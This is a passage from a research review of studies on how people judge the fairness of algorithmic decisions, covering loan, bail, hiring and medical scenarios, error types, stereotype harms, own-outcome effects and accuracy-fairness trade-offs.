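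People may care more about accuracy when a lot depends on a decision, and some may trust a machine to get it right. Starke and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment on criminal risk and skin cancer in which respondents gave more weight to accuracy, and less to inequality between groups, when the stakes were high. Other results fit this explanation less well. Starke and colleagues also review a 2017 qualitative study in which participants put ethical considerations above accuracy. Rasel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw more risk leaned towards protective fairness criteria such as equality of opportunity, which requires a system to approve the same share of each group's deserving applicants.

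The meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues, however, found no reliable effect of stakes on perceived fairness for decisions at work, and a 2023 comparison of a home loan with a holiday loan found no evidence of one. One possible reason is that people who see only one kind of case compare it with what is normal for that kind. A participant who reads about a mortgage would judge the bank against other banks, not against Netflix. The interviewees had banks and Netflix in mind at once, which would make the difference in consequences easy to notice.

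### Wrongly refused or wrongly accepted

The same error counts can look better or worse depending on which errors a person minds. In the earlier loan example, each group had 100 applicants. The bank refused 12 good borrowers in group A and 6 in group B, and approved 4 people in group A and 7 in group B who went on to default. If r is the harm of a wrongful refusal and a is the harm of a wrongful approval, the total harm is 12r + 4a for group A and 6r + 7a for group B.

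| How bad the errors are | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad (r = 1, a = 1) | 16 | 13 |
| A wrongful refusal is three times as bad (r = 3, a = 1) | 40 | 25 |
| A wrongful approval is three times as bad (r = 1, a = 3) | 24 | 27 |

Group A is worse off unless a wrongful approval is more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. An applicant who would repay has good reason to worry about refusals. Someone whose relative was ruined by a loan she could never afford might worry more about approvals. In bail decisions, the two errors affect different people, because wrongly detaining a defendant harms the defendant, while wrongly releasing one may put the public at risk.

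Some evidence suggests that people care which error a system makes. In the 2020 experiment on criminal justice, respondents preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. Accuracy counts both false positives and false negatives, so respondents seem to have singled out the error that hurts an innocent person. But they were choosing how to spread errors between groups, and weren't asked to rate how harmful each error was. The loan experiment by Mok and colleagues included no wrongful approvals, so it can't show whether people judge the two errors differently. Rasel and colleagues note that little research has examined how people see the two types of error in different settings.

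In this evidence, the severity of a harm is hard to separate from the stakes of the decision. Choosing housing is a more important decision than choosing a film, and a bad housing recommendation also does more damage. Separating the two would require cases where the decision is the same and only the consequence of a mistake changes.

### Which harms people expect from a biased system

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked people what kind of damage they expected from a system they knew to be biased. The study used short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, which covered five ways bias enters a system, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, or staff letting a tool meant to assist them make the decision by itself. Each scenario addressed the reader as a patient or job applicant, a developer, or the institution using the system. The 251 participants,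 students at two European universities, each read two scenarios and picked up to two harms per scenario from a list. ChatGPT-4 also answered every question as an extra annotator.

People's answers varied more clearly with the setting, healthcare or hiring, than with the type of bias. For patients, "diminished health and well-being" was the most common answer, or tied for it, under all five types of bias, and between 47% and 80% chose it. For job applicants, the usual answer was a lost opportunity, which 58% chose when the training data were unrepresentative and 72% when the developers had tested the system on the wrong population. People named different harms when asked about the patient's or applicant's social group. Between 42% and 79% expected stereotyping of patient groups under four of the five types of bias, while in hiring many expected the system to demean the group.

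Tantalaki and colleagues tested, for each role, whether the pattern of harms differed between the five biases. The difference was clear for patient groups (p = 0.001). In four other cases, it was significant only at a lenient threshold of 0.10, and in three it wasn't significant even at that level. Each scenario had only about 16 responses, so the tests could easily have missed small differences.

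When asked about harm to the healthcare institution, at least half of the participants chose "diminished health and well-being" for four of the five biases. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the institution's reputation, but it seems at least as likely that participants were still thinking of the patients.

Most participants studied science or technology, mainly computer science, and all had attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm beforehand. They chose the kind of harm but did not rate its size or the system's fairness. The results therefore suggest what people briefed on AI bias and harm expect to go wrong in a hospital or a recruitment office. They can help researchers design experiments on fairness but can't replace those experiments.

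### Harm from stereotypes

The photo app in the opening table comes from *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed work on harm to a group's image. The researchers first asked which mistakes people connect with stereotypes. They showed 80 Americans the names of everyday objects from a standard collection of labelled images and asked whether Americans associate each with men, women or neither. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype in only 13 of the 80 objects. Most said Americans associate handbags (21 of 23 people) and hair dryers (17 of 20) with women, and ties (11 of 14) and trucks (14 of 18) with men.

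Computer scientists had earlier assumed it was stereotyping when a system wrongly detected forks and spoons in pictures of women or keyboards in pictures of men. In the survey, one person in 26 associated forks with women, and nobody associated spoons with women or keyboards with men. An auditor who counts every such error as a harmful stereotype would include many that the public does not notice.

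Wang and colleagues then looked for two sorts of harm. In one experiment, 600 participants searched a photo album they were asked to imagine was their own, and the results page contained errors. Some saw women wrongly tagged with an oven, which reinforces a stereotype. Others saw men wrongly tagged with an oven, which violates it, or women wrongly tagged with a neutral object such as a bowl. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes, and how they labelled and captioned new pictures. The errors made no reliable difference to any of these. One short session may be too little to shift views absorbed over a lifetime, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from years of such errors.

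In a separate study, 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They rated errors that reinforced a stereotype 0.62 points higher than neutral ones, about 7% of the scale. Almost all of this difference came from women, who rated the stereotype-reinforcing errors 1.06 points higher. Men rated them 0.18 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

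A larger study asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed each error made them feel, using 60 objects such as skirts, footballs and lipstick. Women again found errors that reinforced stereotypes worse than errors that violated them, by 0.25 points, but men found the violating errors worse, by 0.34 points. The difference disappeared in the average over all participants, so a researcher who hadn't split the results by gender would have concluded that it made no difference whether an error reinforced or violated a stereotype.

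Clothing and cosmetics explain most of this. Combining the coefficients that Wang and colleagues report gives these approximate differences.

| Objects | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Things people don't wear, such as trucks | Reinforcing errors worse by 0.49 | No reliable difference |
| Things people wear, such as lipstick | Violating errors worse by 0.20 | Violating errors worse by 0.97 |

The men reacted most strongly to mistakes such as detecting lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reaction may come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, but they measured neither. They separated wearable objects from other objects only after seeing the main results, so another team should test this distinction on new data.

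If that is right, a designer who simply reduced whichever errors people report as most harmful would be giving weight to prejudice. Wang and colleagues conclude that reported harm can't be the only guide to which errors to fix, and that designers should give prejudiced reactions less weight. Their case depends on the explanation being correct. A man who dislikes being mislabelled might have the same complaint as a woman who dislikes it, that the system got him wrong in a way others will laugh at. Researchers can't distinguish this complaint from prejudice using the ratings.

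Nobody in these studies rated fairness. A woman who rates the oven error as very harmful might call the app stupid rather than unfair, though quite possibly she would call it unfair too.

### Eight properties of an input

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to predict fairness judgements about the information a system is allowed to use from people's other beliefs. The study asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The participants were 196 experienced workers on an online job marketplace and 380 people from a panel resembling the US population. All read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then considered ten kinds of information that COMPAS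 uses, each with a sample question, such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?"

Respondents rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed that using each input for this decision was fair. The marketplace workers gave current charges and the defendant's own criminal history an average of almost 6.4. Drug use (4.8) and stability of work and housing (4.5) were rated slightly fair. The criminal history of family and friends (2.8), social life (2.7) and school record (2.7) scored lowest. More than half of the workers called five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of the ten was race or sex.

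Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, which the researchers had drawn from law, philosophy and social science. The researchers used these ratings to predict fairness judgements with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no answers. If p is the probability that a respondent calls an input fair, the model sets log(p / (1 − p)) equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the eight ratings. The researchers fitted the model on half the data and tested it on the other half. Counting neutral answers as "fair", it correctly predicted 88% of the marketplace workers' judgements and 87% of the panel's. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the workers' answers, so the ratings made predictions much more accurate. Most of the model's errors were on answers near the middle of the scale.

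The table gives an odds ratio for each property. When a property's rating goes up by one point and the other seven ratings stay the same, the odds of a "fair" answer, p / (1 − p), are multiplied by that ratio.

| What respondents rated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The information is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Someone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
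| A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can hurt groups that the law protects | 0.95 (not reliable) |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not reliable) |

For a respondent who is equally likely to call an input fair or unfair, one more point of relevance raises the probability of "fair" from 50% to 71%. One more point on the vicious-cycle item, which asks whether using the information can trap people in worsening circumstances, lowers it only from 50% to 46%. It would take about five extra points on that item, nearly the whole scale, to cancel out one point of relevance. Starke and colleagues also identify relevance, reliability and whether the input causes the outcome as the properties that mattered most.

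Perceived harm alone does not fully explain judgements of fairness. Adding answers to the most direct question about harm to groups did not reliably improve the model's predictions once it had the other ratings. In a pilot survey, respondents picked reasons for their judgements from a list, and 74% of answers included relevance. People seem mostly to consider whether a fact about the defendant is relevant to the decision.

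This finding has limits. Every respondent read about bail, where a wrong decision can cost someone their liberty, so the stakes never varied and the regression could not measure their effect. The ratings may also overlap. A respondent who thinks that asking about neighbourhood crime hurts Black defendants may therefore call the question irrelevant, and the regression would then attribute to relevance an effect that began with harm. In another 2018 study that Starke and colleagues review, several of the same researchers asked about possible consequences directly. Respondents were most willing to accept an input when asked to suppose that it made predictions more accurate, and least willing when asked to suppose that it widened disparities between groups. People do seem to consider harm to groups when a question raises it.

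Respondents disagreed most about the two properties linked to discrimination. But a single set of weights predicted at least 80% of the answers of more than 85% of the marketplace workers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about fairness mostly disagree about facts, such as whether a bad neighbourhood leads people to offend, rather than about how those facts bear on fairness. If so, better data could settle some of these disagreements. However, this conclusion assumes that people form their view of the facts before they judge fairness.

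### Does harm come first?

The woman who was refused a loan might think the refusal unfair because it kept her from buying a house. Or she might feel the loss more keenly because she thinks the bank treated her unfairly, just as people are usually more upset to lose £50 to a pickpocket than through a hole in a pocket. If she rates harm and fairness in the same questionnaire, she would report high harm and low fairness in either case. She might also give those answers if she were angry about something else and rated everything negatively.

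Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did more than most to check for this problem. They randomised whether the fairness question came before or after the questions about properties, and they ran a pilot that asked about the properties without mentioning fairness. The ratings in the pilot were distributed almost exactly as in the main survey, so asking about fairness hardly changed how people described the inputs overall. The pilot can't rule out that people judged fairness without being asked, since someone considering a defendant's arrested friends could easily wonder whether it's fair to hold their arrests against him.

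The questionnaire by Rasel and colleagues makes it hard to isolate how perceived harm affects judgements of fairness. Its five scenarios describe a ride-sharing app that charges one friend 320 taka and the other 250 for the same trip, beauty filters that lighten skin, YouTube advertisements that follow gender stereotypes, unsuitable study recommendations, and an AI assistant whose answer about family values leaves out respect for elders and religious tradition. In the ride-sharing scenario, respondents first say whether the pricing is fair, then answer "Why do you think this is unfair?", and only then rate how much it harms them personally. Answering the second question will lead many to convince themselves that they have a complaint before they rate the harm. Comparing the five scenarios would not isolate the effect of harm either, because they also differ in subject, in stakes and in whether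 the harm is financial or to someone's self-image.

Rasel and colleagues report no figures, although their conclusion mentions "preliminary findings" that perceived harm shapes fairness judgements. They describe data collection as still under way, with a target of 450 to 500 participants. They also say in their abstract that they will examine the effect of error type, but none of their scenarios compares a wrongful refusal with a wrongful approval. The most promising items are two questions about a 20% fare increase, one for an urgent trip to hospital and the other for a casual visit. Because the increase is the same, a difference between the two ratings would come from the circumstances, though respondents who see both questions may guess what the researchers are testing.

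A better experiment would randomise the harm and keep everything else fixed. All participants would read the same account of a bank's software wrongly refusing a woman a loan. In one version, another bank lends her the money that afternoon, and in the other she loses the house. If participants who read the second version rate the decision as less fair, the difference in harm must be the cause. The researchers would need to tell participants that the bank could not have foreseen which would happen. Otherwise participants could reasonably expect more care from a bank that knew a house was at stake, and they would be judging its carelessness as well as the harm.

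The opposite experiment would keep the loss fixed and randomise the process. For example, two applicants lose the same house, one after the software applied its rules consistently and the other after it mixed up her file with a stranger's. If participants rate the second applicant's loss as more harmful, the unfair process is making them see more harm. Both effects could exist, and running the two experiments on similar people with the same scales would show which is larger.

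A 2020 study of bail decisions that Starke and colleagues review comes close to the first design. Respondents generally opposed letting an algorithm use race or gender, but support rose substantially once they learned that using this information could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Only their beliefs about the consequences had changed, since the inputs were the same. Supporting a system isn't quite the same as considering it fair, but the result is hard to explain if beliefs about harm only follow from a fairness judgement people have already made.

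When randomising harm is impractical, researchers can have one group rate how harmful each case is and another rate how fair it is, then test whether the average ratings correlate across cases. Using separate groups means that one person's mood cannot affect both ratings. This method needs many cases, because with only ten, as in the COMPAS survey, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Both groups may also be reacting to some other feature of the cases.

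Mediation analysis, a common statistical shortcut, does not show whether perceived harm affects judgements of fairness or the reverse. A researcher might randomise whether a system is biased, measure both perceived harm and fairness afterwards, and calculate how much of the effect on fairness passes through harm. This calculation assumes that perceived harm comes first. If the researcher swapped the two, they would usually find that part of the effect on harm passes through fairness, and they could not tell from the data which order was right.

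## Bias against groups compared with one's own result

People may judge a system by the result it gave them or by how it treats different groups. To compare the two influences, researchers have to assign both at random, which no real bank could allow. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an experiment of this kind that Wang, Harper and Zhu ran in early 2019 with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

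### Passing or failing a biased system

Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk hold a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to exclusive jobs that often pay more. Amazon says only that statistical models decide who gets it. The researchers told participants that Mechanical Turk was testing a new algorithm for awarding it. Participants read how the organisation had developed the algorithm, saw a table of its error rates for different groups, and had to answer quiz questions correctly to continue. They then said whether they expected to pass and gave their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record. The results were in fact random, which participants learned only after rating the system's fairness. Of the 579 people in the analysis, 292 passed and 287 failed.

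Half of the versions showed a biased algorithm. Its error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women; 1.2% for workers under 25 and 9.8% for those over 45; and 0.7% for White workers and between 5.8% and 14.1% for workers in other racial groups. In the unbiased versions, every group's error rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%.

The researchers fitted a linear regression to the ratings, which ran from 1 to 7:

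rating = 4.278 − 1.034 × failed − 0.396 × biased + 0.655 × expected to pass

Each term after the constant counts as 1 if it applies to the participant and 0 if it doesn't. The equation gives these predictions.

| Result and system | Expected to pass | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the unbiased system | 4.93 | 4.28 |
| Passed by the biased system | 4.54 | 3.88 |
| Failed by the unbiased system | 3.90 | 3.24 |
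| Failed by the biased system | 3.50 | 2.85 |

Failing lowered ratings by 1.03 points, or 17% of the scale's range, and bias lowered them by 0.40 points, or 7%. The 95% confidence intervals (0.82 to 1.25 and 0.18 to 0.62) don't overlap. Partial eta squared, calculated from the coefficients and their standard errors, is about 0.13 for failing and 0.02 for bias. Among workers who expected to pass, the predicted rating is 4.54 for someone passed by a system that makes four times as many errors for women as for men, and 3.90 for someone failed by the unbiased system.

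These are averages, and the equation explains only about 18% of the variance in ratings. Individual ratings typically lie about 1.4 points from the prediction, more than twice the gap between those two workers' ratings, so many people who failed must have rated the system higher than many who passed.

Self-interest is the obvious explanation for the effect of failing, and it isn't limited to algorithms. Wang, Harper and Zhu cite a survey of 209 litigants, who thought court officials were fairer when the ruling had gone their way. But a worker who is sure of their record and fails also has some reason to believe that the algorithm makes mistakes, and one of the six fairness items was about such mistakes. Workers who expected to fail had less reason to conclude this when they did fail. Yet they also rated the system lower than workers who had expected to fail and passed (p = 0.02), so evidence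 of error probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

People could expect to fail for reasons other than the quality of their work, though. One participant wrote that being a woman over 54 put her at "at least 2 disadvantages" with the system. Like all participants, she had seen the error rates before predicting her result. Because the regression holds expectations constant, it may leave out the part of bias's effect that came from making people expect to fail.

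The ratio between the two effects also depends on the size of the gap in error rates. A worker either passes or fails, but the researchers could have shown a much wider gap than the only one they tested. The table also didn't distinguish wrongful fails from undeserved passes. A woman could read 10.7% as the share of women whom the algorithm wrongly fails, or as a figure that includes women whom it wrongly passes, and she would presumably mind the second less. This experiment therefore doesn't show that people generally care two and a half times as much about themselves as about discrimination.

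### The builder of the system

The description of the algorithm varied too. Its developers were an outside company, the organisation's own computer scientists, or those computer scientists working with other staff. The algorithm either used machine learning or followed rules that experts had written. The organisation published either many details about it or none, and either let it decide alone or had staff consider each case. None of these features reliably changed the average rating, and together they explained less than 1% of the variance.

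The effect of bias did depend heavily on who built the algorithm. When an outside company built it from hand-written rules, with nothing published and no staff review, bias lowered its rating by 1.07 points, slightly more than failing did (0.89). When the organisation's own computer scientists built an otherwise identical algorithm, the estimated effect of bias was only about 0.10. The next table averages over the other features, giving each version equal weight.

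| Who built the algorithm | Effect of bias | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside company | −1.05 | −1.16 |
| In-house computer scientists | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| In-house computer scientists and other staff | +0.02 | −1.15 |

The main finding, that one's own result had a larger effect than bias on perceived fairness, comes from the two in-house versions. In the outside-company version, the two effects were about equal.

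Wang, Harper and Zhu suggest that workers trust an in-house team to have good reasons for unequal error rates, such as higher overall accuracy, and suspect that contractors don't have the workers' interests at heart. This would explain the ratings for unequal error rates better than those for equal ones. Participants rated the outside company's algorithm about 0.6 points lower than the in-house computer scientists' algorithm when the rates were unequal, but about 0.4 points higher when they were equal. Perhaps participants expected more of a specialist firm and marked it down further for falling short, but the researchers didn't ask them about this.

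Publishing details backfired, making the effect of bias 0.49 points worse. This result is shakier than the two involving the builder, which both had p-values below 0.001. It only just reached the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and it was one of ten combinations tested in the model.

The effect of failing was 0.56 points larger for women than for men, and 1.14 points larger for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with a higher degree. Participants with higher degrees barely changed their ratings according to their own result, which Wang, Harper and Zhu take as a sign that education helps people think beyond their own interest. But only 70 participants had higher degrees, and they may also have had less at stake if they relied less on the marketplace for their income. Participants with low computer literacy gave ratings 0.29 points lower, whatever their result. Bias did not lower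 women's ratings measurably more than men's, although the table of errors gave women more reason to object.

### Later studies of good and bad results

People's own results also matter a great deal in newer studies. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested 929 participants using four scenarios in which an AI allocated resources, varying whether the result was favourable and how much participants learned about the process. A favourable result was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the AI. How much they learned about the process made no difference on average, as in the 2019 experiment, and this time the statistical analysis gave positive evidence of no effect.

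The same German research group found much the same with real decisions, in the field experiment on university course topics. Esch and colleagues collected data for four semesters, until the results were at least three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The evidence suggested that students found the process equally fair whether a lecturer or an AI had supposedly allocated the topics. Telling them that the process was fair made no difference either. Their view of its fairness depended strongly on how much they liked their topic, though students who already resented the procedure might have liked any topic less.

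Esch's group takes these findings as support for using AI more widely to allocate topics, since an AI can match more students to their preferences than a lecturer can. That would probably raise the average rating, but we would learn little from that average about the students who still get their last choice, or about whether the same kinds of student keep getting it.

Job applicants seem to react similarly. A press release by Becker (2026) at the Technical University of Munich reports that applicants mostly trusted the avatars that interviewed them until they were rejected. It appears to describe the avatar interviews by Lau and colleagues, in which everyone received the same rejection, so there were no successful applicants for comparison. In another experiment, nearly 250 people applied for a role they wanted and were either accepted or rejected. According to the University of Kansas' *Job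 applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, employers who insist that their AI is unbiased should not expect applicants to believe it.

*For me or against me?* reports five studies comparing reactions to AI and human decisions. It suggests that outcome favourability, or whether a decision goes in a person's favour, may help explain why press coverage often presents the use of AI in organisations as unfair while some recent surveys find that people consider it fair. One plausible reason is that people whom an algorithm has refused make better news stories than people it has approved.

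None of these newer studies seems to have compared a personal result with a table of group error rates. They replicate half of the 2019 experiment, so the comparison still rests on one sample, one qualification and one set of numbers.

### Judging a disparity with nothing at stake

When people have no result of their own to consider, their judgments about which disparity is unfair depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed participants ten imaginary defendants or patients, along with each one's actual outcome and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory, comparing up to 20 pairs each. A program chose each new pair from 9,262 possible ones, based on the participant's earlier answers, to find which of four formal criteria best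 predicted their choices.

Demographic parity, which here means that each prediction is made at equal rates across groups, matched the judgments of 80% of the 100 people who judged crime predictions and 73% of the 100 who judged cancer predictions. Almost nobody's judgments matched the other three criteria, all of which compare errors. The remaining people's judgments could not be matched with confidence to any of the four.

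Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to check by eye, because it doesn't depend on actual outcomes. One participant complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which would be a problem only if those predictions were wrong. To test whether the effort of counting errors had driven the result, Srivastava and colleagues gave 40 more people a version that did the calculations for them. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 people who judged crime predictions, but only 9 of the 20 who judged cancer predictions. Ease of checking may therefore explain part of the preference, at least in medicine.

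In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people to compare two models for granting bail, each fair by one criterion and unfair by another. The figures came partly from data on COMPAS, the risk tool discussed earlier. For example, one model wrongly denied bail to 35% of both White and African-American defendants but was accurate for 79% of one group and 53% of the other. The other model was accurate for 61% of both groups but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other.

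Most people chose to equalise wrongful bail denials rather than accuracy. When the disparity hurt White defendants, 54% chose equal wrongful denials and 15% chose equal accuracy. When it hurt African-American defendants, the shares were 57% and 18%. When the alternative was demographic parity in granting bail, people preferred equal wrongful denials only if White defendants would otherwise lose out. They showed no reliable preference if African-American defendants would lose out.

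Harrison's participants saw percentages and were told that the error meant denying bail to someone who would have turned up for trial. Srivastava's participants saw ten coloured figures and had to work out who had suffered an error. They were also picking the more discriminatory algorithm, whereas Harrison's participants were picking the one they would like a city to use. Someone could easily find unequal predictions more discriminatory and still think it more important to avoid locking up harmless people.

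In nine of the twelve versions of Harrison's experiment, participants did not reliably prefer one model over the other, and in each of those nine, each model was preferred by at least 24% of participants. A city would therefore disappoint a sizeable minority whichever criterion it chose.

Participants in the experiment also distinguished bias from unfairness. They rarely called a biased model fair, but 39% of them rated at least one model low on both bias and fairness. One explained that a model wrongly denying bail to 35% of each group was not biased, because it treated them equally, but that 35% "still seems like a high error rate". To address this objection, an auditor would need to report how high the error rates are as well as whether they are equal.

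### The price of equality

Equalising results between groups usually reduces accuracy, and Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, measured how much accuracy people would give up. They illustrate the trade-off with 20 loan applicants in two groups. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores group membership and applies the same threshold to everyone. It makes six errors, but approves 83% of the good borrowers in one group and only 60% in the other. Lowering the threshold for everyone nearly closes the gap but raises the number of errors to nine. Lowering it only for the disadvantaged group leads to seven errors, but treats the groups differently, which may be illegal.

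In August 2023, 1,975 US adults each made twelve choices between an "equal treatment" algorithm and an "equal impact" algorithm, which narrows the gap between groups but loses some accuracy. The cases concerned loans, insurance and healthcare. Respondents chose equal impact 53.5% of the time. Two features affected their choices far more than the others.

| Size of the feature | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
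| Chose equal impact, by how much accuracy it cost | 65% | 56% | 39% |
| Chose equal impact, by how much equal treatment disadvantaged a group | 47% | 53% | 61% |

Making the consequences of a refusal severe instead of moderate added only three percentage points.

Few people can picture what it means for a group to be "20% more likely to be misclassified", so Mourali and colleagues repeated the exercise with counts. They told 594 people about a bank whose equal treatment algorithm, in the most unequal version, wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of each. Support for equal impact was 83% when it lowered accuracy by two points and 15% when it lowered accuracy by fifteen. Support also rose with the gap between women's and men's wrongful refusal rates under equal treatment, from 29% when the gap was four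 points to 73% when it was twenty.

If equal numbers of men and women qualify, the two algorithms in that version refuse the same number of good borrowers. The equal algorithm moves ten refusals in every hundred from women to men, and any further loss of accuracy must come from approving people who later default. Respondents therefore gave up equality to avoid a loss that would fall on the bank and its defaulting borrowers, not on the applicants it wrongly refuses. Few of them probably worked this out, and the text had told them that accuracy was good for the bank's profits.

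Srivastava and colleagues had included a similar puzzle in a short survey about accuracy and equality. The most accurate algorithm in the survey was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and the most equal one was right for 86% of both. The equal algorithm was less accurate for women too, so someone who prefers the unequal one for cancer screening may care just as much about women's health as someone who prefers the equal one.

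### Beliefs about the cause of a disparity

People also judge a disparity by what they think produced it. In July 2020, a representative sample of 1,009 US adults considered tools that estimate how dangerous it would be to release a defendant before trial (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021, *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*). Without further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 76% strongly preferred it. For gender, 65% preferred a tool that ignored it.

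Other respondents first read a short argument for using race. According to the argument, police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let White men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence of danger for a Black defendant than for a White one. A tool that ignores race would therefore overestimate the danger that Black defendants pose. After reading this, respondents no longer had a reliable average preference for the race-blind tool. The argument for using gender, that women are less likely to commit violent crimes, also raised support for using it, though the evidence for this effect was weaker (p = 0.048). The arguments had about as much effect on 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

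Another group saw only numbers, for example that the blind tool would release 50% of Black defendants and the race-specific tool 70%. Support for using race grew with the share of Black defendants released, but it never reached the level seen among people who had read the argument. When those people explained why they now supported using race, they rarely said that more Black defendants would go free. Many said that the predictions would be better. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that people value blindness as a way to protect disadvantaged groups. The comments suggest that explaining why the blind tool makes wrong predictions about people may persuade more than promising better results for a group.

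A general statement that a system is unjust affects fairness ratings much less. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, some participants read an explicit statement that hiring or bail decisions are unjust to marginalised groups. For hiring, this lowered only the rating of procedural fairness, with a partial eta squared of 0.01. For bail, it lowered ratings of three kinds of fairness, with values of 0.02 to 0.04. Participants already considered both areas unfair on average, so the statement may have added little to what they believed.

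Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, looked directly at causes. The MIT researchers described a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races, A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there were three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

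- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants knew nothing about them, participants favoured equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the unequal system got the highest average rating. Participants reliably rated it above the equal compromise, but its lead over the system with high accuracy for both groups was less certain.

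That last comparison is odd because the first system is as good as the third for Race A and better for Race B. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and judged any departure from it. Participants may also have doubted that a single system could reach 88% for both races, and suspected that somebody had manipulated it.

The amount of data on each race also mattered. When the race with the more accurate model had three or twenty times as much data, the unequal system had no statistically reliable lead, but when that race had less data, the lead was reliable in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept unequal accuracy more readily when one group's cancers seem harder to detect than when the hospital has simply collected too little data on that group. This is a sensible reading, because a hospital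 can fix a shortage of data. But participants never gave their reasons, and the unequal system still had the highest average in every version, including those with unbalanced data.

The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through a computer science department, graduate residences and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint. People who know less about machine learning might not connect a shortage of data with a less accurate model, in which case they would have no reason to excuse one disparity and condemn the other. Another 295 people started the survey but didn't finish it or failed the quality checks. The answers date from November 2023 to January 2024.

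### Ratings and complaints as evidence of fairness

Many organisations ask users how satisfied they are, but the answers may not show whether a system is fair. Suppose the bank from the opening example asks every applicant to rate its system, and they react like the Mechanical Turk workers who expected to pass. The bank approves 52% of group A and 31% of group B, and nobody knows about the difference. The average rating would be 4.44 in group A and 4.22 in group B. This gap of about 0.2 points comes entirely from the difference in approval rates, and it would be the same whether the bank was discriminating or group B really had fewer good borrowers.

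The bank could also raise its rating without becoming fairer, either by approving more applicants or, at less cost, by keeping its table of biased error rates secret. On the same coefficients, approving an extra 38% of applicants would offset the whole effect of publishing the table (0.396 / 1.034 = 0.38).

Complaints have a similar weakness, since people who are refused have far more reason to complain than people who are approved. A bank that tightens its lending will probably get more complaints even if it treats everyone alike. Borrowers it should have refused will rarely complain before they default, and may not complain even then.

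Wang, Harper and Zhu recommend that anyone who uses feedback to evaluate fairness should measure outcome favourability and account for it. The simplest way is to compare people who got the same result, such as refused women and refused men. If the refused women give lower ratings, the bank should look for a reason other than the difference in approval rates, such as worse explanations or more mistakes in the women's files.

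But comparing only refused applicants can hide the discrimination the bank is looking for. If its system wrongly refuses more women than men, those extra refusals are the discrimination, and the comparison doesn't count them. Refused women and refused men might be equally angry even if far more of the women were wrongly refused. To find that out, the bank has to check which applicants would have repaid, which a satisfaction survey can't measure.

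## How race, gender, politics and experience change the judgement

A bank that compares ratings from refused women and refused men assumes that both groups would react alike to the same treatment. If women rated every system lower than men did, the bank could learn nothing about its own conduct from a gap between their ratings. The assumption seems reasonable on the whole. Starke and colleagues found only a few studies up to March 2021 in which traits such as age, gender or education affected perceived fairness. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, even a table of errors that disfavoured women didn't lower women's ratings measurably more than men's.

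But a trait that doesn't change average ratings can still matter a good deal in particular cases, above all when a system disadvantages the rater's own group.

### When the loser is oneself

For *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kim, Lee and Oh surveyed 604 Americans in August 2022, 442 of them White and 162 people of colour. They asked each participant to think of a friend of a different race who matched them in gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them did worse. For example, a banking website offered one of them higher interest rates, or an airport kiosk sent one of them to an immigration officer. Half of the participants, chosen at random, did worse in every scenario, and for the other half the friend always did worse.

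After each scenario, participants answered "How fair or unfair is this outcome for you?" on a scale from 1 to 7, as well as questions about trust, emotion and doubt. The averages below are calculated from the regression coefficients that Kim and colleagues report.

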